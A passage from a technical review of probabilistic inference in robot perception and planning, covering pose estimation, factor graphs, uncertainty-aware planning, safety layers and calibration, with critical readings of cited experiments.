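A neural network handles the second factor by proposing boxes from the colour image, each with a confidence score. Many detectors discard boxes below some threshold, and if the correct box is among them, no later step can recover it. GRIP keeps them all. It then estimates the pose as follows:

1. Draw 625 candidate poses, with more of them in boxes with higher confidence.
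2. Use a graphics engine to render the depth points that the camera would record if the object had each pose.
3. Score each pose by how many rendered points lie within 5 mm of a measured one.
4. Copy high-scoring poses, drop low-scoring ones, and shift the copies slightly at random.
5. Repeat until the best score reaches 0.9 or the limit of 400 rounds.

The score is

$$W(q)=0.1\,w_{box}+0.1\,I_b+0.3\,I_r+0.25\,I_e+0.25\,I_p$$

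where $w_{box}$ is the network's confidence and the $I$ terms are the fractions of matching points: inside the box, over the whole object, along edges and on flat surfaces. The first two terms depend on the network's box, so the network controls 20% of the score and the depth geometry 80%.

The inductive bias here comes from image formation, since a solid object of known shape in a given pose can produce only certain depth readings. The split into two factors also assumes that colour gives no further information about the pose once the box and the depth image are known. This assumption fails for a box whose front and back differ only in the printing.

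GRIP scores its candidate poses against the same depth image in every round, which pulls them closer together without adding information. Their final spread therefore isn't a probability, though the poses may look like a belief. Chen and colleagues more accurately call this stage an optimisation. It gives the robot a best guess but no reliable measure of how far off that guess might be.

They tested GRIP on 40 tabletop scenes containing 15 kinds of household object. They photographed each scene once in normal light, three times in darkness or under a single lamp, and three times with the objects piled together. They trained GRIP's detector on 2,500 video frames and compared the system with a published, ready-trained version of PoseCNN, a pose-estimation network, followed by a step that adjusts its answer to fit the depth points. Their accuracy score converts to an average error in which any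 miss above 4 cm counts as 4 cm:

| Condition | PoseCNN with depth adjustment | GRIP |
|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 2.3 cm | 1.6 cm |
| Altered light | 2.3 cm | 1.9 cm |
| Objects partly hidden | 2.6 cm | 2.0 cm |

GRIP was more accurate in all three conditions, but its lead shrank from 0.7 cm in normal light to 0.5 cm in altered light. This supports the claim that checking against rendered depth improves accuracy, but not the stronger claim that it makes a system less sensitive to changed conditions, since PoseCNN's error hardly changed with the lights off.

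GRIP also had some poor results that the averages don't show. It did worse than PoseCNN on the mug, the pitcher and the scissors in every condition, and for scissors in altered light its average error was 3.3 cm against PoseCNN's 1.7 cm. Thin parts such as handles return few depth points, which leaves little to check the pose against. GRIP also confused two clamps that differed only slightly in size. For a robot that will hand people scissors, the scissors result matters more than the overall average.

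Rendering hundreds of candidates takes time. GRIP's poses usually settled after about 150 rounds, which took just under 10 seconds. Liu, Calderoni and Bahar (2020), in *Hardware Acceleration of Monte-Carlo Sampling for Energy Efficient Robust Robot Manipulation*, timed a simpler version of the method that needs about 50 rounds per object. On a Jetson TX2, a small low-power computer, rendering and comparing alone would take about 10 seconds per object. They cut the total to about one second by using an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, that drew less than 4 watts. About 52% of the estimates were within 4 cm of the true pose.

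Liu and colleagues count one second as real time because a robot arm needs a few seconds to move each object. That's reasonable for tins on a table, but a person can walk 1.6 metres in that second, so a robot couldn't rely on this method to track people.

### Factor graphs with learned terms

The number of particles needed grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. If ten particles are enough to cover one quantity, covering six takes a million. GRIP needs only 625 because its detector narrows the search. A robot estimating its whole path, with three numbers at each of 300 time steps, has a 900-number state, which is too large to cover with particles.

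A factor graph handles such problems by splitting the model into many small terms, or factors. One factor might link two successive positions through the motion between them, and another might link a single position to a single camera image. The inductive bias is conditional independence: quantities without a shared factor affect each other only through the quantities in between. With bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, the most probable path $X$ is the one with the lowest total cost:

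$$\hat X=\arg\max_X\prod_i \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\lVert r_i^{\theta}(X)\rVert^2_{\Sigma_i^{\theta}}\Big)=\arg\min_X\sum_i \lVert r_i^{\theta}(X)\rVert^2_{\Sigma_i^{\theta}}$$

Each $r_i$ is a mismatch, such as the difference between the robot's position according to the camera and its position on the path. $\Sigma_i$ is the expected size of that mismatch, and a larger $\Sigma_i$ gives the mismatch less weight. Both can come from a neural network.

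Suppose a robot's wheel sensors place it 10 metres along a corridor, with a margin of error of 0.5 metres, and a neural network places it at 12 metres from camera images, with a margin of 1 metre. The best estimate from both is 10.4 metres. If someone then walks in front of the camera and the network raises its margin to 10 metres, the estimate drops to 10.005 metres and the camera has almost no effect. This works only if the network has learned when to raise its margin.

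In *Differentiable Factor Graph Optimization for Learning Smoothers* (2021), Yi, Lee and colleagues trained neural networks inside a smoother, which re-estimates the whole path as readings arrive, whereas a filter keeps only its estimate of the current state. During training, they started the solver at the true path, ran it for a fixed number of steps, and adjusted the networks to reduce how far the solver's estimate drifted from that path.

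In one test, a red disk moved among 25 others that often hid it. When Yi and colleagues trained the camera network separately, its margin of error equaled its typical error, which could never exceed the size of the area the disk moved in. Training through the solver produced much larger margins whenever another disk covered the red one, so the smoother relied on the motion model instead of the image. The smoother tracked the disk more accurately than the Kalman filters (which store the belief as a single bell curve) and LSTMs it was compared with.

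They also estimated the path of a real car from its video, on roads that were not in the training data. The table gives the error after 100 video frames, scaled to 100 metres of driving.

| Method | Position error | Heading error |
|---|---|---|
| Smoother, trained through the solver | 14.6 m | 7.6° |
| Smoother, parts trained separately | 16.9 m | 7.2° |
| Kalman filter, trained through the loop | 16.8 m | 7.4° |
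| LSTM | 75.8 m | 37.8° |

The smoother's lead over the Kalman filter is only weak evidence that it is more accurate, since both position errors have standard errors of about a metre. Its lead over the LSTM is much larger, but the LSTM was a weak baseline. After 100 metres on a straight road, an estimator that always reported the car at its starting point would be wrong by 100 metres. Yi and colleagues also quote results from *How to Train Your Differentiable Filter* (2020), in which an LSTM that also used the car's equations of motion had a heading error of only 7.9° per 100 metres, close to the filters, although its position error was still 54 metres. Some of the advantage in such comparisons therefore comes from the equations of motion, which engineers can also build into a network, and the rest comes from the inference.

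Training a cost function through a solver can fail if the solver starts at the true answer, because the function only has to keep it there. The learned function can have other low points, and in use, when the true answer is unknown, the solver may settle in one of them. *LEO* (Sodhi, Dexheimer and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this weakness on a small curve-fitting problem.

LEO avoids this by treating the total cost as an energy $E$ and shaping it everywhere the solver is likely to go. In each training round it solves the graph for every recorded trip, which gives a best path and a bell-shaped margin around it. It draws $S$ sample paths $\hat x$ from that distribution, then updates the parameters:

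$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{|D|}\sum_{i}\Big[\nabla_\theta E(\theta;x^{i}_{gt},z^i)-\frac1S\sum_{\hat x^i}\nabla_\theta E(\theta;\hat x^i,z^i)\Big]$$

Here $x_{gt}$ is the true path, $D$ is the set of recorded trips and $\eta$ is the step size. The first term lowers the energy of the true path, and the second raises the energy of the samples. When the samples match the truth, the two terms cancel on average and learning stops. The update uses no gradient through the solver, so it also works with fast solvers that don't provide one.

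Sodhi and colleagues tested LEO with very little data. In simulated navigation, with 30 training trips and 20 test trips, it had lower errors than an LSTM and than search methods that try out parameter values. They also tested it on a real robot that pushed objects across a table and tracked them by touch. With ten training pushes and five test pushes per object, LEO did better than hand-tuned settings. In several of these tests, LEO had to learn only a few noise levels while the LSTM had to learn the whole task, so LEO's success with so few trips isn't surprising. Needing so little data is useful when a robot's owner can't record thousands of examples, but five test pushes per object provide little evidence about rare failures.

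Solving the graph took about 10 milliseconds in navigation, for a path of 900 numbers, and about 50 milliseconds in pushing, far faster than GRIP's rendering. The speed comes from approximating the belief as one bell curve around one best path. Unlike a particle filter, this approximation can't represent the two-peaked belief of a robot that could be in either of two identical corridors.

### Jointed objects

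A hand with 21 tracked joints has a 63-number pose that can easily have several peaks, since a hidden finger may be straight or bent. Opipari, Pavlasek and colleagues (2023), in *DNBP*, keep a separate list of particles for each joint and let neighbouring joints exchange information, a method called belief propagation. The belief about joint $d$ combines the image with messages from its neighbours $s$:

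$$\mathrm{bel}_d(x_d)\propto\phi_d(x_d,z_d)\prod_{s}m_{s\to d}(x_d)$$

$$m_{s\to d}(x_d)=\int\phi_s(x_s,z_s)\,\psi_{sd}(x_s,x_d)\prod_{u\neq d}m_{u\to s}(x_s)\,dx_s$$

The function $\phi$ scores how well a joint position fits the image, and $\psi$ scores how well two neighbouring joints fit together. The message from the knuckle to the fingertip therefore summarises where the tip could be, given everything known about the knuckle from the image and its other neighbours. Engineers used to write these functions by hand, whereas DNBP learns them as neural networks. Its inductive bias is that bodies consist of connected parts, and an engineer still has to supply the graph of connections.

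Opipari and colleagues compared DNBP with an LSTM of similar size on a simulated double pendulum. They trained both on 1,024 short videos in which clutter covered less than 10% of the image, then tested them with up to 95% covered. The two had similar errors on the moving joints at every level of clutter, and the LSTM did better on the fixed joint, whose position it could memorise. On a spider-like figure with three arms, both were off by about 6 pixels in light clutter and by more than 30 when clutter covered over 85% of the 128-pixel-wide image. Using the known structure therefore did not make DNBP more accurate than the LSTM in either test.

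In one test video, the spread of DNBP's particles widened when a block hid more than a quarter of the pendulum and narrowed when the block moved away. The LSTM gave a single position with no estimate of uncertainty. A robot could slow down when the spread widens, but one video isn't enough to establish whether it widens by the right amount.

Belief propagation is exact when the graph is a tree, which has no closed loops. All of DNBP's test graphs were trees. In a graph with a loop, a message can return to its starting point and be counted as new evidence. Nabarro, van der Wilk and Davison (2024), in *Learning in Deep Factor Graphs with Gaussian Belief Propagation*, point out that there is no general guarantee of a correct result on such graphs. For linear models with Gaussian noise, the average of each belief is correct if the messages converge, but the margin of error may not be. Loops are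 hard to avoid in practice. For example, a robot hand holding a cup with two fingers forms one.

### Scenes written as programs

A probabilistic program is code that makes random choices, so each run produces one example of whatever it describes. A program for a tabletop might choose some objects, stand them on the table or on each other, and render the depth image that a camera would record. Perception runs this backwards by searching for the scene that best explains the real image. For a scene $s$ and a depth image $Z$ with pixels $p$, the posterior is

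$$P(s\mid Z)\propto P(s)\prod_{p}P\big(Z_p\mid R_p(s)\big)$$

where $R_p(s)$ is the rendered depth at pixel $p$. A common search method starts from some scene, proposes a change such as turning a box or removing a cup, and accepts the new scene $s'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(s'\mid Z)\,g(s\mid s')}{P(s\mid Z)\,g(s'\mid s)}\right)$$

where $g$ is the probability of proposing that change. Better scenes usually replace worse ones, and occasional steps the other way keep the search from getting stuck. A neural network can supply the first guess or suggest changes.

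Gothoskar and colleagues built 3DP3 (2021) on this principle. 3DP3 represents each object's shape as a block of small cubes and the scene as a graph of which object rests on which. Their later system, Bayes3D (2023), speeds up the search by rendering many candidate scenes in parallel and moving from a coarse grid of poses to a fine one.

The inductive bias is that the world consists of solid objects that block the view behind them and rest on one another. Contact leaves only three unknowns for a box lying flat on a table, two for its position and one for the direction it faces, so a robot may be able to locate it from one visible corner. GRIP's results lend some support to comparing rendered depth with measured depth, but GRIP treats each object separately, so its results don't show whether modelling contact helps.

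If the program has no model of cords, it can't represent the lamp cord looped round the pitcher, and it will treat the cord's depth readings as noise or as part of another object. The robot's belief about the scene may then be precise but omit the cord, which is what matters here.

Multiplying likelihoods over pixels can also make a belief far too confident. Suppose each of 1,000 pixels favours one pose over another by 1%. If their errors are independent, the combined odds are about 21,000 to 1. But if the errors come in patches of 100 pixels, perhaps because a shiny surface distorts a whole area, there are only ten independent pieces of evidence and the odds are 1.1 to 1.

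### Whether the advantage survives more training data

As Jonschkowski and colleagues increased the training set for their mazes from 32 trips to 1,000, the filter's error fell relative to the LSTM's and levelled off at between a tenth and a third of it. With 125 trips, the filter matched the LSTM's performance with all 1,000. They had expected the filter's advantage to be greatest when data were scarce, since a network with enough examples can learn for itself the regularities that the filter assumes. Their explanation is that the filter's assumptions were true of the maze, so more data couldn't expose any error in them.

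When the team trained the LSTM on both driving styles, it performed well on both, and the failure rate of over 80% disappeared. But the team had to know to vary driving style, and in an unstructured setting nobody may know what to vary. Without the extra training, the filter performed much better than the LSTM.

The thousand maze trips amount to about 28 hours of simulated driving, and the car data to roughly 40 minutes of video. Developers can now train pose-estimation networks on far larger collections of synthetic images, and transformers, the type of network used in current language models, have largely replaced LSTMs. GRIP's lead over PoseCNN is therefore weak evidence of how GRIP would compare with a network from 2026. Srivastava and Darve's experiments don't test this either, because they compare only Kalman and particle filters.

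More data can't correct a false assumption built into a model's fixed structure. In a tree-shaped model of a hand, no factor links the tips of neighbouring fingers, so the model allows them to occupy the same space no matter how many hands it is trained on. An end-to-end network doesn't have this fixed structure and could learn from enough video that fingers don't pass through each other.

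## Experiments on planning and control: learned predictions with explicit uncertainty

A robot that knows where it is must still predict where an action will take it. Engineers can write equations for an arm moving through air, but wheels that slip on wet tiles and pushed cartons that may slide or tip over are harder to model this way. For such cases, engineers can fit a learned dynamics model to recordings of earlier motion. Given a state $x_t$ and an action $a_t$, the model gives a distribution over the next state, $p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)$. Planning with the whole distribution, instead of the single most likely outcome, might let the robot learn a task with less practice and avoid moves whose outcome is too uncertain.

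### Gaussian processes and ensembles

A Gaussian process is a model that assumes similar inputs give similar outputs. Its kernel, $k(x,x')$, sets how closely the outputs at two inputs should agree. After the robot has recorded outputs $y$ at a set of inputs, the prediction at a new input $x$ has this mean and variance:

$$m(x)=k_x^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y,\qquad v(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k_x$$

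$K$ contains the kernel values between the recorded inputs, $k_x$ contains those between $x$ and each recorded input, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance. The variance $v$ is epistemic, so it shrinks near recorded data. The noise is aleatoric, and the robot adds its variance separately.

Suppose a robot has measured its wheel slip once, without noise, at 1 m/s, and the kernel is bell-shaped with a length scale of 0.5 m/s. At 1.05 m/s, the standard deviation of the predicted slip is 10% of what it was before the measurement. At 1.5 m/s it is 80%, and at 2 m/s it is 99%, so the measurement barely reduces the uncertainty at that speed. If an engineer wrongly sets the length scale to 1 m/s, the standard deviation at 1.5 m/s falls to 47% of its original value, and the prediction there is overconfident.

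Gaussian processes work best with small datasets, because ten times the data takes about a thousand times the computing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) presents PETS, a method that uses an ensemble of neural networks instead. Each network predicts a distribution over the next state, and disagreement between the networks measures epistemic uncertainty. The networks may still agree on a wrong prediction in situations none of them trained on.

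### Uncertainty over several steps

A plan usually covers many steps, and each prediction starts from the uncertain result of the one before. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020), which builds on PETS, describes how the method handles this:

1. Propose many sequences of actions.
2. For each sequence, predict the distribution of the next state and draw particles from it.
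3. Predict again from each particle, and repeat until the end of the sequence.
4. Score the sequence by the rewards its particles collect.

The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again from wherever it ends up.

How fast the particles spread depends on the kind of uncertainty. Suppose each step of a 25-step path has an error of about 1 cm. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation at the end is 5 cm. If they come from one unknown, such as how slippery the floor is, every step is off in the same direction and the standard deviation is 25 cm. An ensemble can represent this shared error if each particle keeps to one network for the whole path. If particles switch networks at random at each step, the disagreements between networks average out and the planner underestimates how far off course the robot could end up.

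PILCO, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, represents the predicted state at each step with a single bell curve instead of particles. This is fast to compute, but when a pole is about to fall either left or right, the curve is centred on upright, where the pole is least likely to be.

### A limit on the chance of collision

With a predicted distribution, a planner can look for the cheapest actions that keep the chance of a collision below a limit $\delta$:

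$$\min_{a_{1:H}}\ \mathbb{E}[C]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{collision})\le\delta$$

$C$ is the cost of the path, such as its duration, and $H$ is the number of steps. Tabor and Hermans (2025), in *Constrained Stein Variational Gradient Descent for Robot Perception, Planning, and Identification*, mention earlier work that used a limit of 1%.

Suppose a delivery robot can go through a gap with 10 cm to spare on each side or take a longer, wider corridor. If its sideways position in the gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 cm, the chance of touching a side is about 0.09%, and the robot may take the gap. If a wet floor raises the standard deviation to 5 cm, the chance rises to 4.6%, and the robot must take the corridor or reduce its uncertainty by slowing down or taking another sensor reading.

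A planner that only maximises average reward may choose differently, because if one particle in 100 hits a person, the average drops by a hundredth of the collision penalty, and the time saved could outweigh that.

The 1% limit is much weaker if it applies to each step rather than to the whole path, because fifty steps with an independent 1% risk each give a total risk of nearly 40%. The limit also depends on the accuracy of the stated probabilities, whose errors are largest for rare events. If a robot estimates its standard deviation as 3 cm when it is really 5 cm, it will enter the gap, and it will hit a side in 4.6% of attempts.

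### Learning from seconds of practice

The early experiments with these models mostly tested data efficiency. In the cart-pole task, a pendulum hangs from a cart on a track, and the controller must push the cart back and forth to swing the pendulum up and balance it. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) reports that PILCO learned the task on a real cart from a total of 17.5 seconds of experience. The researchers supplied the form of the controller and a cost function but no equations for the cart's motion.

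*Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) comes closer to isolating the effect of accounting for uncertainty. Its method, Black-DROPS, needed about 20 seconds of interaction to learn the cart-pole task, compared with 16 for PILCO. Versions of Black-DROPS that ignored the model's variance needed more data and gave less consistent results. Using the variance helped less on a simpler pendulum task.

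Chua and colleagues showed that the approach also works with neural networks. On a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, their method, PETS, needed 8 times less data than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times less than Proximal Policy Optimization, two standard methods that learn by trial and error without a dynamics model. On several benchmark tasks, PETS eventually matched the performance of such methods.

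These results matter for safety because a robot can damage things while it practises, and a method that needs 125 hours of practice instead of one gives it 125 times as long to do so. But a cart on a track can't hurt anyone, and learning a task quickly doesn't show that the robot will do it safely.

### Planning as inference

Another family of planners applies Bayes' rule to the plan itself. The robot starts with a prior over trajectories, $p(\xi)$, and asks which of them are likely given that the trajectory is a good one, written $\mathcal{O}=1$:

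$$p(\xi\mid\mathcal{O}=1)\ \propto\ \exp\big(-\alpha\,C(\xi)\big)\,p(\xi)$$

The cost $C$ is high for trajectories that miss the goal or hit obstacles, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly cost counts. The prior can come from equations of motion or from a network trained on recorded trajectories. Chang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Iterative Proximal Variational Inference Motion Planning*, use a bell-shaped prior from the robot's equations of motion and look for the bell-shaped distribution $q$ that minimises

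$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[V(\xi)]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(\mu,\mathbf{K})\big)$$

$V$ is the collision cost. The KL divergence measures how far $q$ departs from the prior, which has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\mathbf{K}$. It also penalises $q$ for being too narrow. Since a wide bundle of trajectories has a low collision cost only where there is plenty of room, the planner tends to choose wide passages.

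The resulting probabilities are computed from the plans' costs and don't measure the chance of a collision. Suppose a shortcut that clips a table has a travel cost of 3 and a collision penalty of 1, and a clear detour costs 5. With equal priors and $\alpha=1$, the shortcut gets a probability of 73%. With $\alpha=5$, it gets 99%, although it hits the table either way. Raising the penalty to 10 with $\alpha=1$ makes the detour far more probable, but the shortcut still has a probability of about 0.03%. Such a penalty is a soft constraint, which discourages collisions without ruling them out.

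For complicated priors, no formula gives the result directly, so planners draw samples from it. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from recorded trajectories. It starts with random noise and cleans it up over many small steps until a plausible trajectory emerges. At each step, the planner can also push the trajectory towards lower cost:

$$\nabla\log p(\xi\mid\mathcal{O}=1)=\nabla\log p(\xi)-\alpha\nabla C(\xi)$$

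The network supplies the first term, and the cost function supplies the second. The cost function's push is only approximate while the trajectory is still noisy, so the final trajectory may still contain a collision.

Stein variational methods move a set of $N$ trajectories together. Each trajectory $\xi_i$ takes repeated steps of size $\varepsilon$:

$$\xi_i\leftarrow\xi_i+\frac{\varepsilon}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[k(\xi_j,\xi_i)\,\nabla_{\xi_j}\log p(\xi_j\mid\mathcal{O}=1)+\nabla_{\xi_j}k(\xi_j,\xi_i)\Big]$$

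The first term pulls each trajectory towards higher probability, giving the most weight to the gradients of similar trajectories. The second pushes trajectories apart, so that some may pass to the left of a pillar and others to the right. If someone then blocks the left side, the robot already has a trajectory on the right.

Tabor and Hermans replace the soft penalty with a hard constraint, giving every colliding trajectory a probability of zero. Because the probability is zero everywhere inside an obstacle, it doesn't indicate which way to move a trajectory to get it out. One of their solutions adds a separate push out of the obstacle and adjusts it until every trajectory is clear. The finished plans avoid every obstacle in the planner's model.

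### What kept the Stein planner out of collisions

Naveed, Sahai and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Stein Variational Clarity-Aware Informative Planning*, tested a Stein planner with and without a separate safety check. The robot's task was to keep its information about an area up to date, for example by measuring smoke, while some of that information went out of date faster than the rest. The planner penalised collisions softly. The check, called gatekeeper, worked as follows:

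1. Follow each planned trajectory up to several possible switching times.
2. From each of those points, add a backup manoeuvre that should end where a backup controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.
3. Simulate the combined path and reject it if it hits an obstacle or doesn't end in such a place.
4. Carry out the cheapest path that passes. If none does, continue with the last approved path.

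They ran 100 randomized trials in four simulated environments, varying the robot's starting position and the size and location of the obstacles. The robot spent an average of 2.94% of its time in collision with soft penalties alone, and none with the check.

The planner was the same in both versions, so the improvement came from the check. For each candidate, the check simulates one predicted path using known equations of motion and known obstacles, then accepts or rejects the candidate without using probabilities. The experiment therefore supports adding a safety filter to a planner. It also shows that planning with Bayesian inference can still lead to regular collisions.

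The Stein planner may have helped by giving the check several different trajectories to choose from. It took 70 milliseconds to plan six seconds of movement, and the check took another 40. A planner without Stein inference gathered about as much information but took 700 milliseconds. Running that planner with the same check would show whether the Stein method contributes anything to safety besides its speed.

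Zero collisions in 100 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3%. Naveed and colleagues also prove safety under certain assumptions, such as having an approved path at the start. The simulations don't test those assumptions well, because the check had an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings. In two demonstrations with a real drone, 17 motion-capture cameras tracked its position and the planner added padding around each obstacle. A drone in a collapsed building would have to locate both itself and the obstacles with its own sensors.

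### Exploring when the hazards are unknown

The gatekeeper check depends on knowing where the hazards are, but a robot crossing unfamiliar ground has to learn this as it moves, ideally without running into them. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process to learn how hazardous each place is from sensor readings taken along the way. The robot treats a place as safe only if the predicted hazard plus a margin for uncertainty stays below a threshold. In the strictest version, the robot must also be able to reach the place and return without passing through unsafe states, even when its movements go partly wrong.

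This method was compared with an earlier one that also uses a Gaussian process but ignores randomness in the robot's own motion. Both methods could check the next intended position and replan.

| Test in simulation | Trials per method | Earlier method: reached goal | Earlier method: became unsafe | Explorer: reached goal | Explorer: became unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot on a grid | 80 | 35% | 65% | 100% | 0% |
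| Ground robot, continuous motion | 425 | 42% | 50% | 70% | 7% |
| Arm pushing past objects | 55 | 36% | 51% | 82% | 4% |

Unlike the Stein planner's result, this result supports planning with explicit uncertainty. Both methods used a belief about the hazards, and also accounting for uncertainty in motion prevented most of the violations. The grid test was extreme, though, because the robot moved in the intended direction only 35% of the time and otherwise veered diagonally.

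The planner's estimate of the randomness in the motion was also almost exact. In the continuous test, its assumed variance was 0.1025, against a true value of 0.1. A real robot on unknown ground would have a much rougher estimate. Shinde and colleagues attribute the remaining violations mainly to poorly chosen Gaussian process settings, and warn that too long a length scale can lead to unsafe actions, as in the wheel-slip example.

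More cautious planning also succeeded less often. When the planner gradually reduced its margin each time it got stuck, it reached the goal in 88% of the continuous trials instead of 70%, but unsafe outcomes rose from 7% to 10%. In the third test, a robot arm had to push past identical-looking containers of different weights without tipping any beyond 18 degrees. Assuming slightly more randomness reduced violations from two to none, but also reduced successes from 45 to 42. With only 55 trials, neither change is strong evidence.

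The method also ran on a real arm, with snack tubes containing varying amounts of rock and foam. It succeeded in both arrangements, while an arm that headed straight for the goal knocked tubes over. This shows that the method can run on hardware, but the baseline is too weak to show how much the uncertainty estimate helped.

### Learning from failures

A robot can use its failures to improve its model. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that predicts the result of each action as relations between objects, such as "the cup is on the shelf". If the observed relations differ from the prediction, the robot records a failure and repeats the action in a simulated copy of the scene. If the simulation reproduces the real result, the learned model was at fault. Otherwise, the simulator doesn't match reality well enough, and the method can't correct the failure.

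One failure is too little data for retraining a large network. The robot therefore uses Stein inference to create 20 simulated scenes with the same relations as the one where it failed, and chooses actions whose results its model is most uncertain about. It then retrains on what happens. Huang and colleagues tested several approaches on a table-tidying task, with 300 simulated trials each:

| Approach | Success |
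|---|---|
| Original model, trained on 40,000 actions | 11% |
| 20 untargeted examples added | 13% |
| 2,000 untargeted examples added | 16% |
| Replanning after a failure | 24% |
| Targeted examples, generated one at a time | 45% |
| Targeted examples, generated by repeated sampling | 53% |
| Targeted examples from Stein inference | 86% |

Targeting made the largest difference, and Stein inference added another substantial gain. The version that generated examples one at a time had the same objective but scored lower, which suggests that the gain came from moving the samples jointly and keeping them varied. On a real robot, the success rate was about 80%, with ten trials for each number of objects.

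These are failures to finish a task, and the method needs at least one such failure before it can help. That's acceptable if the failure is a misplaced cup, but not if it is an injury. As with a new release of Waymo's software, earlier evidence may not apply to the retrained model. Huang and colleagues leave safe deployment in open environments as an unsolved problem.

### Built-in structure or more data

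Each of these methods relies on structure that an engineer chose, such as a kernel, a set of motion equations or a list of relations. Researchers disagree about how much of this structure future robots will need. Some expect large generalist policies to learn safe behaviour from enough examples, while others want to build in physics, geometry or Bayesian inference.

The case for learning from data is that nobody can write down every rule for a kitchen, but people demonstrate many of them without thinking. Training can also produce safety behaviour that would be hard to program, such as the emergency stops of Long and colleagues' simulated humanoid. But they trained that controller for one purpose, so it provides little evidence about whether a generalist policy would pick up such a skill by itself.

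Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, tested whether safe demonstrations are enough. They trained two generalist policies further, $\pi_0$ and OCTO, on demonstrations without unsafe behaviour, then ran each with and without a safety layer called ATACOM. An engineer describes the safety limits as functions $g(x)\le 0$, where $x$ is the robot's position, and the layer changes the policy's action accordingly:

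$$a_{safe}=a_{drift}(s)+a_{err}(s)+B(s)\,a_{policy}$$

$B(s)$ reshapes the action so that taking it in the current state $s$ doesn't break a limit. If a hand just above a table is moving forwards and down, the layer keeps the forward motion and removes the downward motion. The drift term compensates for motion that would occur without any action, and the error term brings the robot back if a disturbance has pushed it past a limit. The policy chose actions 15 times a second, and the layer corrected them 60 times a second.

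A real arm controlled by $\pi_0$ picked up fruit and other objects and put them in a box. It often hit the table or knocked over obstacles without the layer, even though $\pi_0$ had been trained on about 300 safe demonstrations. Adding the layer kept the arm within the limits in all three tasks. The average time rose from 23 to 25 seconds, and the success rate was similar overall, rising on the easiest task and falling on the hardest. OCTO was tested on simulated air hockey, with 500 episodes at each stage of training. It got better at scoring as training went on but kept breaking the limits unless the layer was active.

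This is good evidence that a few hundred safe examples don't guarantee safe behaviour on their own, but it doesn't show what would happen with a thousand times as many. Tölle and colleagues argue that some of the necessary data would be too dangerous to collect, such as recordings of people or animals entering a robot's workspace. Simulation avoids that danger, but the data is useful only if the simulated people behave realistically.

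ATACOM's inductive bias is geometric. The layer treats its limits as exact and doesn't compute a probability distribution over object positions. If a camera places a box 3 cm too far to the left, the arm can stay within the limit and still hit the box. A probabilistic version could widen the limit to allow for camera error. With a standard deviation of 1 cm, an extra 2.3 cm on one side would cover 99% of errors in that direction. The results therefore support building in structure, but they don't show that the structure should be Bayesian inference.

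They also depend on learning from large datasets. Tölle and colleagues located obstacles with SAM2, a large pretrained network that outlines objects in images. The layer would not protect an object without a bounding box, such as an unmarked lamp cord. The researchers drew the boxes themselves to make the tests reliable, so the experiment doesn't show how well the layer works when a robot has to find all the obstacles on its own.

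In the position paper *Bayesian Inverse Physics for Neuro-Symbolic Robot Learning*, which reports no experiments, Arriaga, Adam and colleagues (2025) make the broader case for structure. They argue that no internet-sized collection of robot data exists, and that covering every combination of task, place and robot would take an impractical amount of data. OpenVLA, a generalist policy, was trained on 970,000 demonstrations, whereas language models train on trillions of words or parts of words. The paper also calls it wasteful to run a physics simulator millions of times to train a network to imitate it, when the robot could use the physics directly. However, this still requires inputs such as friction and weight, which a robot often doesn't know.

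Bayesian inference is one way to handle unknown inputs. In *A Causal Bayesian Network and Probabilistic Programming Based Reasoning Framework*, Cannizzaro, Groom and colleagues (2024) had a simulated robot predict whether a tower of three blocks would stand. The robot sampled 50 possible arrangements of the blocks, allowing for errors in its measurements, and ran each through a physics simulator. Over 1,000 towers, 88.6% of its predictions were correct, but about one in 22 of the towers it judged stable fell. When it used such predictions to decide where to place blocks, it succeeded 94.2% of the time. The model allowed for uncertain positions, but the blocks were identical cubes of known size, which made the task much easier than it would be with a pile of unfamiliar objects.

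The two sides are partly compatible, since a layer like ATACOM can be added to any policy, however much data the policy was trained on. They still disagree about whether more data would eventually make the layer unnecessary. To test that, researchers could train the same policy on 300, 3,000 and 30,000 demonstrations and count collisions with the layer on and off. The tests would need to include hazards that nobody had listed for the layer, because a policy trained on broad data might do better on those.

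## Measurements of whether a robot's uncertainty matches its errors

A planner that limits collision risk to 1% and a safety layer that widens its margins to allow for camera error both need accurate probabilities. Engineers test these probabilities by comparing a robot's estimated uncertainty with its actual errors over many trials. Most of the usual measures are averages, so a robot can score well and still be badly wrong in the few cases where someone could get hurt.

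### Checking stated probabilities

Expected calibration error groups predictions by their stated probability and compares each group with what happened:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b-\bar p_b\big|$$

$N$ is the number of predictions and $n_b$ the number in group $b$. $\bar p_b$ is the group's average stated probability, and $\bar y_b$ is the share of its cases in which the event occurred.

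Suppose a robot approaches a tall shelf 10,000 times, each time states a 1% chance that a person is behind it, and finds a person 100 times. Its calibration error is zero. But if 50 of those people were there during the 100 approaches made at dusk, the true chance at dusk was 50%. Splitting the data by lighting would reveal the problem, if someone had recorded the lighting.

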